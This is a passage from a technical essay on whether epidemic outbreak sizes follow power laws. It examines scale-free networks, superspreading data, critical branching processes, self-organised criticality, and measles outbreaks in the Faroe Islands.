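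The result fitted their data on computer viruses. Among 814 viruses recorded between 1996 and 2000, strains typically survived for 6 to 14 months at low prevalence, although antivirus software usually appeared within weeks. A model with an ordinary threshold could explain this only if every virus happened to spread at a rate just above it.

Holme (2019), in *Rare and everywhere*, points out that the epidemic threshold vanishes only in an infinite network. In a Barabási–Albert network of 8 billion people with three links per newcomer, the best-connected person would have about 270,000 contacts, and the formula gives a threshold of about 0.03. Limiting each person to 1,000 contacts would raise the threshold to 0.06, and a limit of 100 would raise it to 0.09. Hubs make it considerably easier for a disease to persist, but a realistic limit on contacts restores a threshold of the same order as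 in a uniform population.

The behavior of an epidemic also depends on the exponent α. According to *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks*, the threshold vanishes for α between 1 and 2, and epidemics behave as they do in ordinary networks only when α is above 3. These results concern whether a disease can persist, and they don't imply that outbreak sizes follow a power law.

### How many real networks are scale-free

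Broido and Clauset tested 928 network data sets from biology, technology, transport and social life. They fitted a power law to the upper tail of each, checked whether the fit was plausible, and compared it with alternatives. Only 4% met their strictest standard, which requires α between 1 and 2, and 49% showed no evidence of a power law. A lognormal fitted as well or better in 88%. More than a quarter of the data sets were networks of fungi or slime moulds, which are not expected to be scale-free, but leaving them out raises the share meeting the strictest standard only to 5%. No social network met either of the two strictest standards.

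Voitalov and colleagues replied that real networks are noisy and need not follow a pure power law. Even the Barabási–Albert model produces one only at large degrees. They found that Broido and Clauset's fitting method often performs poorly on networks that deviate in this way. They applied three estimators of ξ that allow for deviations, and counted a network as power-law if all three gave ξ above 1/4 (equivalently, α below 4). Of the undirected networks in their collection of 115, 49% passed.

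The objection to the fitting method is a good one, because a strict test can reject networks that preferential attachment produced. But meeting the looser standard doesn't show that the threshold vanishes, which requires α of 2 or less. Voitalov and colleagues call their cut-off of 1/4 arbitrary, and a sample from a broad lognormal can also pass it, because its estimated ξ falls towards zero only slowly as the data grow. *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019) instead defends scale-free networks by comparing each network with small random samples of its own nodes. Many changed with sample size as a finite piece of a scale-free network should.

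The estimates are also fragile near α = 2. Wang (2026), in *Automatic Threshold Selection Leaves Finite-Degree Bias in Network Power-Law Fits*, refitted 3,440 degree sequences from Broido and Clauset's collection. Many nodes share the same degree, and the standard method may include only some of the nodes tied at the threshold. In 9.9% of fits, the estimate fell on different sides of 2 depending on whether few or nearly all of the tied nodes were included. In one co-authorship network, changing the range of thresholds searched moved the estimate of α from 6.0 to 3.0.

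For epidemics, ⟨k²⟩ matters more than whether a network counts as scale-free. If most networks had α between 1 and 2, the ratio ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩² should rise strongly with network size. Broido and Clauset found no such general pattern, and networks with a few hundred nodes often had higher ratios than networks thousands of times larger. This is more direct evidence against a vanishing epidemic threshold than the failure of a power-law test. They accept, though, that a scale-free model can be useful for locating a threshold when the real degrees are merely heavy-tailed.

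### Whether superspreading is fat-tailed

Contact-tracing data record how many people each case infects, so researchers can use them without mapping a network. Wong and Collins (2020), in *Evidence that coronavirus superspreading is fat-tailed*, collected 60 events in which one person infected more than six others, 45 from SARS-CoV-2 and 15 from the original SARS virus. The largest involved 187 infections. They estimated α at between 1 and 2, which implies an infinite variance. This rules out the negative binomial distribution that epidemiologists usually assume, because its tail is exponential. The estimate of α stayed below 2 when they added random errors of up to 50% to the counts and removed up to ten events.

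Daouia, Stupfler and Usseglio-Carleve (2023), in *Extreme value modelling of SARS-CoV-2 community transmission using discrete generalized Pareto distributions*, objected to pooling data from the two viruses because the two largest events both came from the original SARS virus and a statistical test indicated that the two datasets had different distributions. They also used a method designed for whole numbers, because repeated values make the usual estimators unstable.

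| SARS-CoV-2 data | Index cases | ξ | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and Collins's 45 events | 45 | about 0.25 | about 4 |
| Two Indian states, 2020 | 88,527 | 0.24 | 4.2 |
| South Korea, first half of 2020 | 5,165 | possibly 0 | unclear |
| South Korea, summer 2021 | 33,903 | 0.21 | 4.8 |

The larger samples are more convincing, partly because health authorities collected them systematically, whereas a literature search is more likely to find large events. If an event twice as large were twice as likely to be published, α for the published events would be one lower than its true value. The evidence for SARS-CoV-2 therefore favours a fat tail with finite variance. Far out in the tail, about 1 in 16,000 events that exceed a given size would also exceed ten times that size if α = 4.2, compared with about 1 in 50 if α = 1.7. The tail looks much fatter for the original SARS virus, but that estimate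 depends on 15 events.

Fat-tailed superspreading would not by itself lower the epidemic threshold. The k² in the formula applies only if people who infect many others are also more likely to catch the disease. *The counterintuitive implications of superspreading diseases* distinguishes superspreading caused by many contacts, as in the recent mpox outbreak, from superspreading with a biological cause, where some people are more infectious. In the biological case, superspreaders need not be especially likely to become infected, and whether the disease can spread depends only on the average number of people each case infects.

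The distinction also affects how an epidemic can be controlled. Wong and Collins simulated an epidemic among 1,000 people with an average of ten contacts each. In a Barabási–Albert network, isolating everyone with more than ten contacts, about a fifth of the population, stopped the epidemic. In a network with an exponential tail, the same rule isolated about half the population and still did not stop it. The rule works only if people's number of contacts identifies the superspreaders, which it would not do for a disease whose superspreading has a biological cause.

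## Critical spreading: outbreak sizes when each case causes one more

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of new cases that one case causes, and an outbreak's size is its total number of cases, counting the first. If R is exactly 1, outbreak sizes have a power-law tail with α = 1/2. This critical value of R separates outbreaks that must die out from outbreaks that can keep growing. The randomness of individual infections is enough to produce the tail, without shocks that hit every case together or differences in growth rate.

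### Building an outbreak from one case

The simplest model is a branching process, also called a Galton–Watson process. One person catches the disease and infects a random number of others. Each of them infects a random number more, drawn independently from the same distribution, and the outbreak ends when a generation infects nobody.

The model ignores any immunity after recovery, so the same person can catch the disease twice. Britton and Pardoux (2018), in *Stochastic epidemics in a homogeneous community*, show that this makes little difference early on. In a population of N, the chance that the first n infectious contacts reach the same person twice is at most about n²/2N. For the first 300 contacts in a city of a million, that is under 5%.

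If everyone is infectious for the same length of time and meets others at random, the number of people a case infects has a Poisson distribution. The chance that an outbreak has n cases then has an exact formula. To derive it, suppose a health worker interviews the cases one at a time from a waiting list that starts with only the first case. After each interview, the worker crosses off that person's name and adds the names of the people they infected. The outbreak has n cases if the list runs out after n interviews.

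For the list to be empty at that point, the n cases must have infected n − 1 people between them. They must also come in an order that keeps the list from running out early. If three cases infected 2, 0 and 0 people, for example, the list lasts for three interviews only if the 2 comes first. Britton and Pardoux prove that this pattern is general. Of the n ways to rotate a sequence of n numbers that add up to n − 1, exactly one keeps the list going to the end. All the rotations are equally likely, so

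P(n) = (1/n)·P(X₁ + X₂ + … + X_n = n − 1)

where X₁ is the number of people the first case infected, and so on. With Poisson transmission, the sum is itself Poisson with mean Rn, which gives

P(n) = e^(−Rn)·(Rn)^(n−1)/n!

This is the Borel distribution. At R = 1, 37% of outbreaks stop at one case, 14% at two and 7% at three.

Replacing n! with Stirling's approximation, √(2πn)·nⁿ·e^(−n), shows what happens for large n:

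P(n) ≈ n^(−3/2)·e^(−n(R − 1 − ln R)) / (R√(2π))

At R = 1, the term R − 1 − ln R is zero, leaving only the power of n. The density exponent is 3/2, so α = 1/2, and the chance that an outbreak exceeds n cases is about 0.8/√n. At any other R, the term is positive and the power law ends at a cutoff of around 1/(R − 1 − ln R) cases. Near the critical point, the term is close to (1 − R)²/2. *Topological properties of epidemic aftershock processes* (Baró, 2019) gives the same form for earthquake aftershocks, which seismologists model in the same way. Halving the distance to R = 1 therefore makes the cutoff about four times larger.

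| R | Average size | Cutoff | Chance of more than 100 cases | Chance of more than 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 190 | 1.7% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 20,000 | 7.1% | 1.7% |
| 1 | infinite | none | 8.0% | 2.5% |

Below the critical point, successive generations average 1 case, R cases, R² cases and so on, so the average outbreak size is 1 + R + R² + …, or 1/(1 − R). A disease with R = 0.9 is about 2,500 times less likely than one with R = 1 to cause an outbreak of more than a thousand cases.

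### Why the exponent is one-half

The exponent does not depend on the Poisson assumption. P(n) is 1/n times the chance that n random numbers add up to n − 1. At R = 1 the sum averages n, and by the central limit theorem it typically differs from n by about √n. The chance that it equals a particular value near n is therefore proportional to 1/√n, so P(n) is proportional to n^(−3/2).

Antal and Krapivsky prove in *Outbreak size distributions in epidemics with multiple stages* (2012) that the exponent is the same for any distribution of new cases per case with a mean of 1 and a finite variance, σ². The variance only changes the constant. The chance that an outbreak exceeds n cases is about 0.8/(σ√n), so a higher variance makes large outbreaks rarer. With Poisson transmission, where σ² = 1, 0.8% of critical outbreaks exceed 10,000 cases. If σ² is 11, which requires strong superspreading, only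 0.24% do, because most cases infect nobody and most chains end early.

Below the critical point, a higher variance also raises the cutoff, which is about 2σ²/(1 − R)². For example, if infectious periods vary exponentially instead of all being equal, the cutoff at R = 0.9 rises from 190 cases to 360. An analyst who knows R but not the variance can therefore misjudge the tail considerably, even though α at the critical point is unaffected.

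### Above the critical point: fizzle or epidemic

When R is above 1, the Borel formula still gives the chance of each finite size, but the chances add up to less than 1. The missing probability, as *A primer on the use of probability generating functions* (2018) explains, is the probability of an epidemic, meaning an outbreak that would never end in an infinite population. Call it z. An outbreak dies out only if every chain that the first case starts dies out, and with Poisson transmission this gives

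1 − z = e^(−Rz)

In a real population, an epidemic ends when too few people are left to infect. The same equation gives its final size. Let z now be the share of the population that has caught the disease by the end. Those zN people made RzN infectious contacts, spread at random over N people, so the chance of escaping all of them is e^(−Rz). This chance must equal the share who escaped, 1 − z.

For R = 1.5 the solution is z = 0.58, so with Poisson transmission a single case has a 58% chance of starting an epidemic, which would infect about 58% of the population. The two figures match only because transmission is Poisson. If infectious periods are exponentially distributed instead, the chance of an epidemic falls to 1 − 1/R, or 33%, but an epidemic still infects about 58%. The share infected rises from 18% at R = 1.1 to 80% at R = 2.

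Almost no outbreaks end at a size between these two outcomes. At R = 1.5, the sizes of outbreaks that fizzle have a cutoff of about 11 cases, and the chance of passing 100 cases and then fizzling is about 1 in 5 million. In a city of a million, an epidemic infects about 583,000 people, give or take a thousand or so. Britton and Pardoux describe this distribution as clearly bimodal, with one group of sizes near zero and the other at a fixed share of the population.

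On a log-log plot, S(n) would fall over the first few dozen cases, stay flat at 58% from about 100 cases to more than half a million, and then drop almost vertically, whereas a power law would be a straight line. Combining outbreaks from cities of different sizes would make the drop more gradual, but the shape of the tail would then come from the distribution of city populations, not from how the disease spreads.

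It is hard to tell from small outbreaks whether R is above or below 1. By the Borel formula, outbreaks with R = 1.5 that die out have the same size distribution as all outbreaks with R = 0.63. The probability of any given size also changes smoothly as R passes 1. *Computing total progeny distributions of multi-type Galton–Watson processes* (Okada and Nishiura, 2026) shows that this smooth change also occurs in outbreaks with several types of case, such as children and adults who infect different numbers of people.

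As Corral points out, a historical record mixes outbreaks with different values of R. This mixing changes the exponent. If R varies smoothly from outbreak to outbreak across a range that includes 1, the outbreaks that end on their own after about n cases come mostly from those with R within roughly 1/√n of 1. This multiplies P(n) by another factor of 1/√n and raises α from 1/2 to 1.

Epidemics make this power law easy to miss. If R is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 2, about 1 outbreak in 2,000 exceeds a thousand cases and then ends on its own, while about a quarter become epidemics. Nearly all the large events in such a record are therefore epidemics, and their sizes depend on R and the size of the population.

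### The largest critical outbreak in a finite population

The power law at R = 1 has to end somewhere, because every infection leaves fewer people to infect. Ben-Naim and Krapivsky, in *Size of Outbreaks Near the Epidemic Threshold*, locate the end by estimating the average outbreak in two ways. Suppose the largest critical outbreaks infect M people out of N. If sizes follow the power law up to M, the average size is roughly √M. But once M people have caught the disease, R has fallen from 1 to 1 − M/N, and outbreaks with that R average 1/(1 − R) = N/M cases. Setting √M equal to N/M gives

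M ≈ N^(2/3)

For 8 billion people, that is about 4 million infections, or 0.05% of the population. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate because the argument drops constant factors. The scaling itself is well supported. It implies that the average critical outbreak grows as N^(1/3), which Anders Martin-Löf established in 1998. Ben-Naim and Krapivsky confirmed this growth law in *Scaling Behavior of Threshold Epidemics* (2012), using up to a billion simulated outbreaks in populations of up to a billion.

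The critical behaviour holds when R is within about N^(−1/3) of 1, where N is the population size, so the allowed range narrows as the population grows. The range is about 0.9 to 1.1 for a village of 1,000 people and about 0.9995 to 1.0005 for the whole world. The largest critical outbreaks last about N^(1/3) infectious periods. For 8 billion people and an infectious period of a week, that is nearly 40 years. Births, waning immunity and new variants would change R during that time.

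The largest pandemics therefore cannot have been critical outbreaks of this simple kind. Corral puts the world population at the time of the Black Death at around 400 million, for which N^(2/3) is about 540,000 infections. The Black Death killed about 250 times that many people, which is more than any plausible constant factor could explain.

The limit also rules out many smaller epidemics. If 1% of infected people die, 4 million infections mean 40,000 deaths, fewer than the median epidemic on Cirillo and Taleb's list. Their fitted α of 0.62 is close to 1/2, but it is not good evidence of critical spreading because they fitted it to epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths. Even in today's population, a critical outbreak could reach that size only if the disease killed at least about 5% of those it infected.

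The limit assumes that the outbreak starts from one case and has R = 1 from the beginning. An epidemic might instead grow fast until control measures bring R down to 1, with many people already infected. If k people are infected when R reaches 1, and k is much larger than N^(1/3), about √(2kN) people catch the disease in total (Krapivsky 2020, *Infection process near criticality*). With a million people infected at that point in a world of 8 billion, the total is about 130 million, enough for a pandemic.

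However, critical spreading then no longer produces a power law. The standard deviation of that 130 million is only about 1 million, by Krapivsky's formula for the variance. Such pandemics would differ in size almost entirely because of differences in k, the number of people infected when control measures took hold. Since total infections are proportional to √k, a power law in k with exponent 1 would give them a power law with exponent 2. A fat tail would have to come from the growth phase.

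### What changes the exponent

Several changes to the simple model keep the power law at the critical point but alter α enough to matter for prediction.

| Situation | α | Chance that an outbreak past 100 cases also passes 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| R = 1, finite variance in transmission | 0.5 | 10% |
| R = 1, transmission with a power-law tail of exponent 1.5 | 0.67 | 4.6% |
| R = 1, steady infection from an outside source equal to 0.2 of a case | 0.4 | 16% |
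| R = 1 in two linked populations | 0.25 | 32% |

**Extreme superspreading.** The argument for α = 1/2 relies on the central limit theorem, which requires a finite variance. The variance is infinite if the number of people a case infects has a power-law tail with exponent β between 1 and 2, as Wong and Collins estimated for coronaviruses. The sum of n such numbers then typically differs from its mean by about n^(1/β), which is more than √n, so it is less likely to equal n − 1. Repeating the calculation gives α = 1/β, between 1/2 and 1. Saichev, Helmstetter and Sornette derived this result for aftershocks in *Power Law Distributions of Offspring and Generation Numbers in Branching Models* and checked it with simulations.

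More extreme superspreading therefore gives a thinner tail of outbreak sizes, which Corral calls counterintuitive. Because R is fixed at 1, if a few people infect hundreds, most people must infect nobody, so more outbreaks die out early. In *Finite-time scaling for epidemic processes with power-law superspreading events*, Falcó and Corral (2021) find the same effect when R is slightly above 1. For β = 1.5, the chance that an outbreak survives is proportional to (R − 1)², whereas with finite variance it is proportional to R − 1.

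The outbreaks that survive are larger. At R = 1, the average number of current infections, counting extinct outbreaks as zero, stays at 1 whatever the pattern of transmission. If only 1% of outbreaks are still active, they must average 100 current infections each, and if 0.1% are active, 1,000. Falcó and Corral warn that this is a form of survivorship bias, since health authorities see only the outbreaks that have not yet died out. They also point out that critical outbreaks produce a power law in sizes even without superspreading, so a power law is not evidence of superspreading.

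When R is below 1, power-law superspreading also replaces the exponential cutoff with another power law, because one person who infects x others starts x new chains at once. Saichev and colleagues show that the far tail then has the same exponent as superspreading, α = β. With R = 0.9 and β = 1.5, α changes from about 0.67 to 1.5 at around a thousand cases.

The effect can matter even when the variance is finite, since Baró's simulations show the same far tail for larger values of β. But in the larger SARS-CoV-2 samples, β appeared to be a little over 4. With that value, α = 1/2 at the critical point, as in the simple model, and the far tail is very steep below the critical point.

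**Linked populations.** A critical outbreak that starts from k cases typically reaches about k² cases before it ends, as long as k² is well below N^(2/3). If one critical process supplies the starting cases for another, k has α = 1/2, and the total in the second process has α = 1/4. Antal and Krapivsky derive this for diseases with several infectious stages, where each further stage halves α.

Singh, Schneider and Myers (2013), in *The structure of infectious disease outbreaks across the animal-human interface*, find the same exponent for a disease that spreads among animals and passes to people, when R is 1 in both populations. If R is 1 in only one of them, α is 1/2.

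Their model also allows large human epidemics of a disease that spreads poorly between people. Suppose R is 1.5 among animals and 0.5 among people, and each infected animal infects 0.4 people on average. If the two populations are equally large and half of all people mix with the animals, a large animal epidemic ends with about 30% of people infected. An estimate of R from human contacts alone would rule out a human epidemic of this size. Singh and colleagues note that such an epidemic can follow almost the same course as one sustained by human-to-human transmission.

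**Repeated introductions.** Animals can also carry a disease permanently and keep infecting people at a steady rate. Singh and Myers (2014), in *Outbreak statistics and scaling laws for externally driven epidemics*, measure the strength of this source by ν, the number of extra infectious people who would cause as many infections. They count an outbreak as lasting from the first case until nobody is infected, so chains of infection that overlap in time belong to the same outbreak.

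At R = 1 with ν below 1, they find α = (1 − ν)/2. The tail is fatter than without the source because new introductions keep outbreaks going that would otherwise have ended. When ν exceeds 1, a share 1 − 1/ν of outbreaks would never end in an infinite population, and the others have α = (ν − 1)/2. With ν = 2, for example, half of outbreaks would never end and the rest would have the familiar α of 1/2.

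Even with a steady source, R must be near 1. If R is below 1, the power law still has a cutoff, although outbreaks can be much larger than without the source. With R = 0.9 and ν = 1, an average outbreak consists of ten overlapping chains of ten cases each, or 100 cases.

A strong source raises the maximum size. For ν below 1, the limit is still about N^(2/3), but for ν = 3 it is about N^(4/5), or roughly 80 million infections in a population of 8 billion. This is closer to the size of historical pandemics, but it requires a source that keeps infecting people throughout the outbreak. That condition fits a disease with a permanent animal host better than one that crosses to people once and then spreads between them.

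The exponent in this model also depends on how outbreaks are recorded. If health authorities traced every chain to its own introduction and counted it separately, the sizes would again have α = 1/2, however strong the source. Singh and Myers note that such data are hard to collect, so records usually merge the chains. Two regions with the same disease and the same R could therefore report different exponents, either because one has more contact with infected animals or because one traces its cases more carefully.

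## Judging whether epidemics stay near the critical point

Critical spreading gives outbreak sizes a power-law tail with α = 1/2, but only when R is almost exactly 1. The R of a new disease depends on the pathogen and on how people live, and nothing obvious would make it so close to 1. Criticality can therefore explain a power law only if some process moves R to 1 and keeps it there. Below, size means total cases, except for avalanches and fires.

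### Systems that tune themselves

Some slowly driven systems move to their critical point and stay there without outside tuning, a behaviour called self-organised criticality. Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld introduced the idea in 1987 with a model of a sandpile. The modeller drops grains one at a time onto random sites of a square grid. A site that reaches four grains topples, passing one grain to each of its four neighbours, which may topple too. Grains that cross the edge of the grid disappear. The modeller adds the next grain only when all toppling has stopped, and the size of an avalanche is the number of topplings that one added grain sets off.

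While the pile is low, avalanches are small and few grains reach the edge, so the pile grows. When it is high, large avalanches carry many grains over the edge. The pile settles where as many grains leave as arrive. A grain that wanders at random needs about L² steps to cross a grid L sites wide, so at this balance the average avalanche size must grow in proportion to L². Only the edge of the grid limits how large avalanches can get.

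The forest-fire model of Drossel and Schwabl works in a similar way. Trees slowly grow on the empty sites of a grid, and lightning occasionally strikes a site at random. If it hits a tree, the fire burns every tree connected to that one through neighbouring trees, before any new tree can grow. Suppose a share ρ of sites have trees, each empty site grows a tree at rate p, and lightning strikes each site at rate f. In the long run, as many trees burn as grow, so p(1 − ρ) = f·ρ·s, where s is the average number of trees per strike on a tree. This gives

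s = (p/f)·(1 − ρ)/ρ

In the model, if 40% of sites have trees and growth is 10,000 times as frequent as lightning, the average fire burns 15,000 trees. Fires get larger as lightning becomes rarer. Newman notes that nobody seriously offers the model as a description of a real forest.

Both models combine slow driving with a local threshold and a fast release. Sornette, Johansen and Dornic explain in *Mapping Self-Organized Criticality onto Criticality* that slow driving keeps the amount of activity, such as the number of toppling sites, just above zero, which holds the system at the point where activity first becomes possible. In an epidemic, the activity is the number of people infected, so infections would have to stay very rare.

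Marković and Gros (2013), in *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature*, add that sandpile models need local conservation, meaning that a toppling site must pass on exactly as many grains as it loses. Infections are not conserved in this way, since one case can lead to none or to ten.

Even the standard models do not give a single power law. Marković and Gros's sandpile simulations correspond to α ≈ 0.15 for small avalanches and 0.31 for large ones. *The self-organized critical forest-fire model on large scales* reports growing evidence that the two-dimensional forest-fire model has no single scaling law.

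### Countermeasures as the tuning process

Corral proposes that the human response to epidemics moves R toward 1. Outbreaks with R below 1 stay small, so every large epidemic must have had R at or above 1. Once an epidemic with R above 1 grows large, people act against it and R falls, ideally to slightly below 1. The largest epidemics would then all end up near the critical point, with α = 1/2. Bouchaud (2024), in *The Self-Organized Criticality Paradigm in Economics & Finance*, adds that precautions are burdensome, so people relax them when cases fall, and R rises again. The least effort that stops an epidemic from growing brings R to 1. Corral calls his scenario highly idealised and notes that the result would depend on how R actually changes under control measures.

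Manrubia and Zanette (2021), in *Individual risk-aversion responses tune epidemics to critical transmissibility (R = 1)*, simulated such a response in a population of 10 million with no imposed rules. Each person's probability of exposing themselves to infection fell in proportion to the share of the population infected, and rose again whenever they took a risk and escaped infection. The epidemic came in waves, three when this probability recovered slowly and nine when it recovered four times as fast. The more waves there were, the closer the average of R over the whole epidemic came to 1. They point out that R also stayed around 1 in many countries after the first few waves of COVID-19.

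*Self-adapting infectious dynamics on random networks* (Clauß and Kuehn, 2022) models a government that imposes a lockdown when recent infections pass an upper threshold and lifts it when they fall below a lower one. In one example, 2,000 people have 50 contacts each, and lockdown removes 80% of those contacts. R is 2 without lockdown and 0.4 with it, and infections oscillate. Clauß and Kuehn see a link to self-organised criticality because R fluctuates around 1.

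Neither model supports a power law in final sizes. In Manrubia and Zanette's simulations, the share of people who escaped infection depended only weakly on how strongly people responded, so epidemics that took hold ended at similar sizes. Clauß and Kuehn's example uses a disease that confers no immunity, and its oscillations can continue indefinitely, so there is no final size.

An average R of 1 is also much weaker evidence of criticality than it seems. In the standard model, infections grow at a rate of R − 1 per infectious period. Over T infectious periods, the average R is therefore

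1 + ln(I_end/I_start)/T

where I is the number of people infected at one time. If infections rise from 100 to a million over 100 infectious periods, the average R is 1.09, and if they return to 100 it is exactly 1. Any long epidemic that neither dies out nor infects everyone must have an average R near 1, whatever caused its waves. In the lockdown example, a population that spends three-eighths of its time open and the rest locked down has an average R of 1, although R is never close to 1 at any moment.

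### When the response arrives

The slope of a sandpile adjusts between avalanches, so the pile is already critical when the next one starts. Corral's feedback instead acts on an epidemic that is already large, which removes most of the randomness that produces the power law.

In a population of N people, critical spreading can produce a power law only if the reproduction number R reaches 1 while fewer than about N^(1/3) people are infected, which is about 2,000 for the whole world. Authorities would have to notice a new disease and bring R to 1 before 2,000 people had it at once, without eliminating it.

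People might relax just enough to offset growing immunity, which would keep R at 1 for longer. Even then, chance would matter little. With a million people infected at a time, random variation changes the number by only about 0.1% per generation of cases, so after 50 generations the total would be 50 million, give or take 200,000. Manrubia and Zanette's simplified equations suggest that the plateau could be much higher than a million. In their equations, the share of the population infected hovers around r/(w + r), where w and r are the rates at which caution builds and fades. With the values in their example, the share is 1%, or 80 million people in a world of 8 billion.

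The final size then depends on the plateau's height and duration. If vaccines always take about the same time to develop, they would end many plateaus after a similar delay, and total cases would cluster around a typical value. Even if a plateau of fixed height had a constant chance of ending each week, its total would have an exponential tail, because cases would add up steadily instead of compounding.

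Controls can also push R well below the critical value of 1. If they cut R to 0.8 when 10,000 people are infected, about 40,000 more people catch the disease, give or take 1,100. The total is then nearly proportional to the number infected when the controls took effect. If that number has a power-law tail, the total has one with the same exponent, which is δ/g if the tail comes from halted exponential growth. Such a tail would not require the epidemic to stay near the critical point, and its exponent could take any value.

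### A power law from untuned variation in R

Suppose instead that R simply differs from one outbreak to the next, and nothing tunes it. Outbreaks that end on their own then have α = 1 instead of 1/2, as long as values of R just above and just below 1 are possible. Let ρ(R) now be the probability density of R. Near R = 1, the Borel formula depends on R through the factor e^(−n(R−1)²/2), whose integral over R is √(2π/n). Averaging the formula over R therefore gives

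P(n) ≈ ρ(1)/n²

and S(n) ≈ ρ(1)/n.

This result is less sensitive to superspreading than the critical one. If the number of people each case infects has variance σ², outbreaks of a given large size are σ times rarer at the critical point, but the range of R that can produce them is σ times wider, so the two effects cancel. An analyst should therefore expect a fitted α near 1 from outbreaks that end on their own, even when nothing keeps R near 1.

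Bouchaud gets the same exponent, α = 1, from a sandpile whose slope rises slowly as grains arrive, which raises R. Once R passes 1, a landslide can flatten the whole pile and reset R to zero, so the pile repeatedly passes through the critical point without staying there. The exponent applies to all the avalanches except a separate group of landslides that involve the entire pile.

*Sweeping of an instability* (Sornette, 1994) argued that a notable fraction of the numerical and experimental studies claiming self-organised criticality had in fact found power laws produced by a control parameter moving slowly towards an instability. True self-organised criticality needs feedback that holds the system at the edge of instability. *Critical phase transitions made self-organized* (Sornette, 1992) described this feedback as the system's activity acting back on its control parameter. A power law alone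 does not distinguish the two mechanisms.

In a finite population of N people, the untuned mixture's power law also has an upper limit. An outbreak with R = 1 + ε, slightly above 1, has a probability of about 2ε of becoming an epidemic, which then infects about 2ε of the population. Epidemics of m cases therefore have a density of about ρ(1)·m/(2N²), which rises with m. It overtakes the power law's falling density, ρ(1)/m², at around 1.3·N^(2/3) cases, or 5 million for the whole world. Beyond that, larger sizes are more likely than smaller ones until R is well above 1. This mixture cannot explain a power law in epidemics that killed more than 200,000 people, because nearly all of them would fall on the rising part of the curve.

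### Measles on islands

The best empirical case for critical epidemics comes from measles on isolated islands before vaccination. Rhodes and Anderson, in *A scaling analysis of measles epidemics in a small population* (1996), examined outbreaks in the Faroe Islands, where the infection often disappeared for long periods. The sizes and durations of outbreaks both appeared to follow power laws. *Linear stochastic dynamics with nonlinear fractal properties* gives the exponents as about 0.3 for size and 0.8 for duration. With α = 0.3, half of the outbreaks that pass 10 cases also pass 100. Rhodes and Anderson found that a simple forest-fire-style model of people on a grid gave similar exponents.

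The Faroe Islands' measles record is much cleaner than a list of historical pandemics. It has monthly counts from 1912 to 1965 for one disease in one place, although birth rates and travel changed over that time. The islands had about 28,200 people, and measles needs a population of between 250,000 and 500,000 to persist, according to Caudron, Mahmud and colleagues (2015), *Predictability in a highly stochastic system*. Each outbreak therefore began with an infected traveller and had a clear end. Survivors were immune for life, and births added about 830 susceptible people a year. In the forest-fire model, births correspond to growing trees and infected travellers to lightning, and each outbreak ended long before births could replace the people it had infected.

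The main weakness of the evidence is the short range of epidemic sizes. At the critical point, the power law extends only to sizes of about N^(2/3), where N is the population. For a population of 28,200 that is about 900, so the power law could cover at most three orders of magnitude. Other mechanisms can also fit data over such a short range. *Linear stochastic dynamics with nonlinear fractal properties* explains the same exponents by multiplicative growth with random factors.

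Variation in R can also give a slope of 0.3 without any mechanism that keeps R near 1. Suppose R at a traveller's arrival is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.2, and every epidemic infects more than 500 people. About 9.6% of arrivals then lead to more than 10 cases and 3.0% to more than 500, so the average slope between these sizes is 0.3 on a log-log plot. The curve is not straight, but that might not be visible in a few dozen outbreaks. The match depends on the upper limit of 1.2, because a limit of 1.5 gives a slope of 0.1.

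The choice between these explanations depends on how well the islanders mixed. If everyone mixes with everyone, an epidemic that starts with R = 1.5 infects 58% of susceptible people and leaves R at about 0.63. Births then slowly push R back up through 1, as in Bouchaud's sandpile, and large epidemics form a separate group. If the disease spreads mainly between neighbours, each outbreak uses up the susceptible people in one patch and leaves other patches untouched, so a patchwork like the forest-fire model's can develop.

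Caudron and colleagues tested the well-mixed version on the Faroe Islands, the Danish island of Bornholm and four districts of Iceland, using records made between 1901 and 1965. For each epidemic, they used births and past cases to estimate how many people were susceptible at the start, then ran 10,000 simulations. The average simulated sizes accounted for between 49% and 88% of the variation in the observed sizes. For the Faroe Islands the figure was 77%, although the simulations greatly underestimated the largest epidemic there.

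Outbreaks near the critical point should be much harder to predict. However, Caudron and colleagues started their simulations of Faroese epidemics only once the smoothed number of reported cases had passed 15 in half a month, and by then most introductions that would fizzle out had already done so. They also fitted the model to the whole record, including the epidemics it was then used to predict. They call their disagreement with Rhodes and Anderson tentative because the data are crude. Still, their results make it likely that the number of susceptible people, which a planner can estimate in advance, explains much of the difference between large and small epidemics.

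### Strains of a disease that is already common

A disease that has circulated at a steady level for years has R = 1, because immunity has built up until each case, on average, causes one more. A new strain that spreads equally well in the same population also has R = 1 from its first case. Its outbreaks are therefore critical, with α = 1/2, even if nobody reacts to them. *Quasi-Neutral Theory of Epidemic Outbreaks* uses near-equality between strains to explain power laws without tuning. In *Self‐organized criticality in human epidemiology*, Stollenwerk (2005) attributes the large swings in meningococcal disease to a related mechanism, "accidental pathogens", that moves the system towards a critical state.

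This tuning happens before the outbreak, as it does in the sandpile, so it avoids the main objection to Corral's argument. The supporting evidence is less specific. *Quasi-Neutral Theory of Epidemic Outbreaks* reports that the variance of meningitis and measles outbreak sizes is very large relative to the mean, and that the ratio grows rapidly with population. But the ratio would also grow this way if epidemics infected a varying share of the population. The mechanism also applies only to strains of an established disease, not to pandemics, whose R starts well above 1 because few people are immune.

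### A checklist for self-tuned epidemics

If epidemics really tune themselves to the critical point, researchers should be able to observe the following:

- R is close to 1 from the first cases. Contact tracing should give values within about 1/√n of 1 for outbreaks that reach n cases, including outbreaks that later died out. A wide spread of values on both sides of 1 points to the untuned mixture.
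- If a response does the tuning, it takes effect while fewer than about N^(1/3) people are infected, and brings R to 1 without pushing it far below.
- Sizes have α near 1/2, or lower if the disease spreads mainly between neighbours, and the cutoff moves up as population grows. There is no separate group of very large epidemics. An exponent near 1 with such a group is a sign of sweeping.
- Size rises faster than duration. Bouchaud gives size as proportional to the square of duration for critical outbreaks in a well-mixed population, so an outbreak that lasts twice as long is about four times larger. On a plateau it is only twice as large. The Faroese exponents imply a factor of about six.
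- The number of susceptible people at the start is a poor guide to the final size.
- More frequent introductions make the average outbreak smaller, as more frequent lightning does in the forest-fire model. Comparing islands that had similar birth rates but different amounts of travel would test this directly.

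## Judging the mechanism for earthquakes, fires, wars, blackouts and cyber losses

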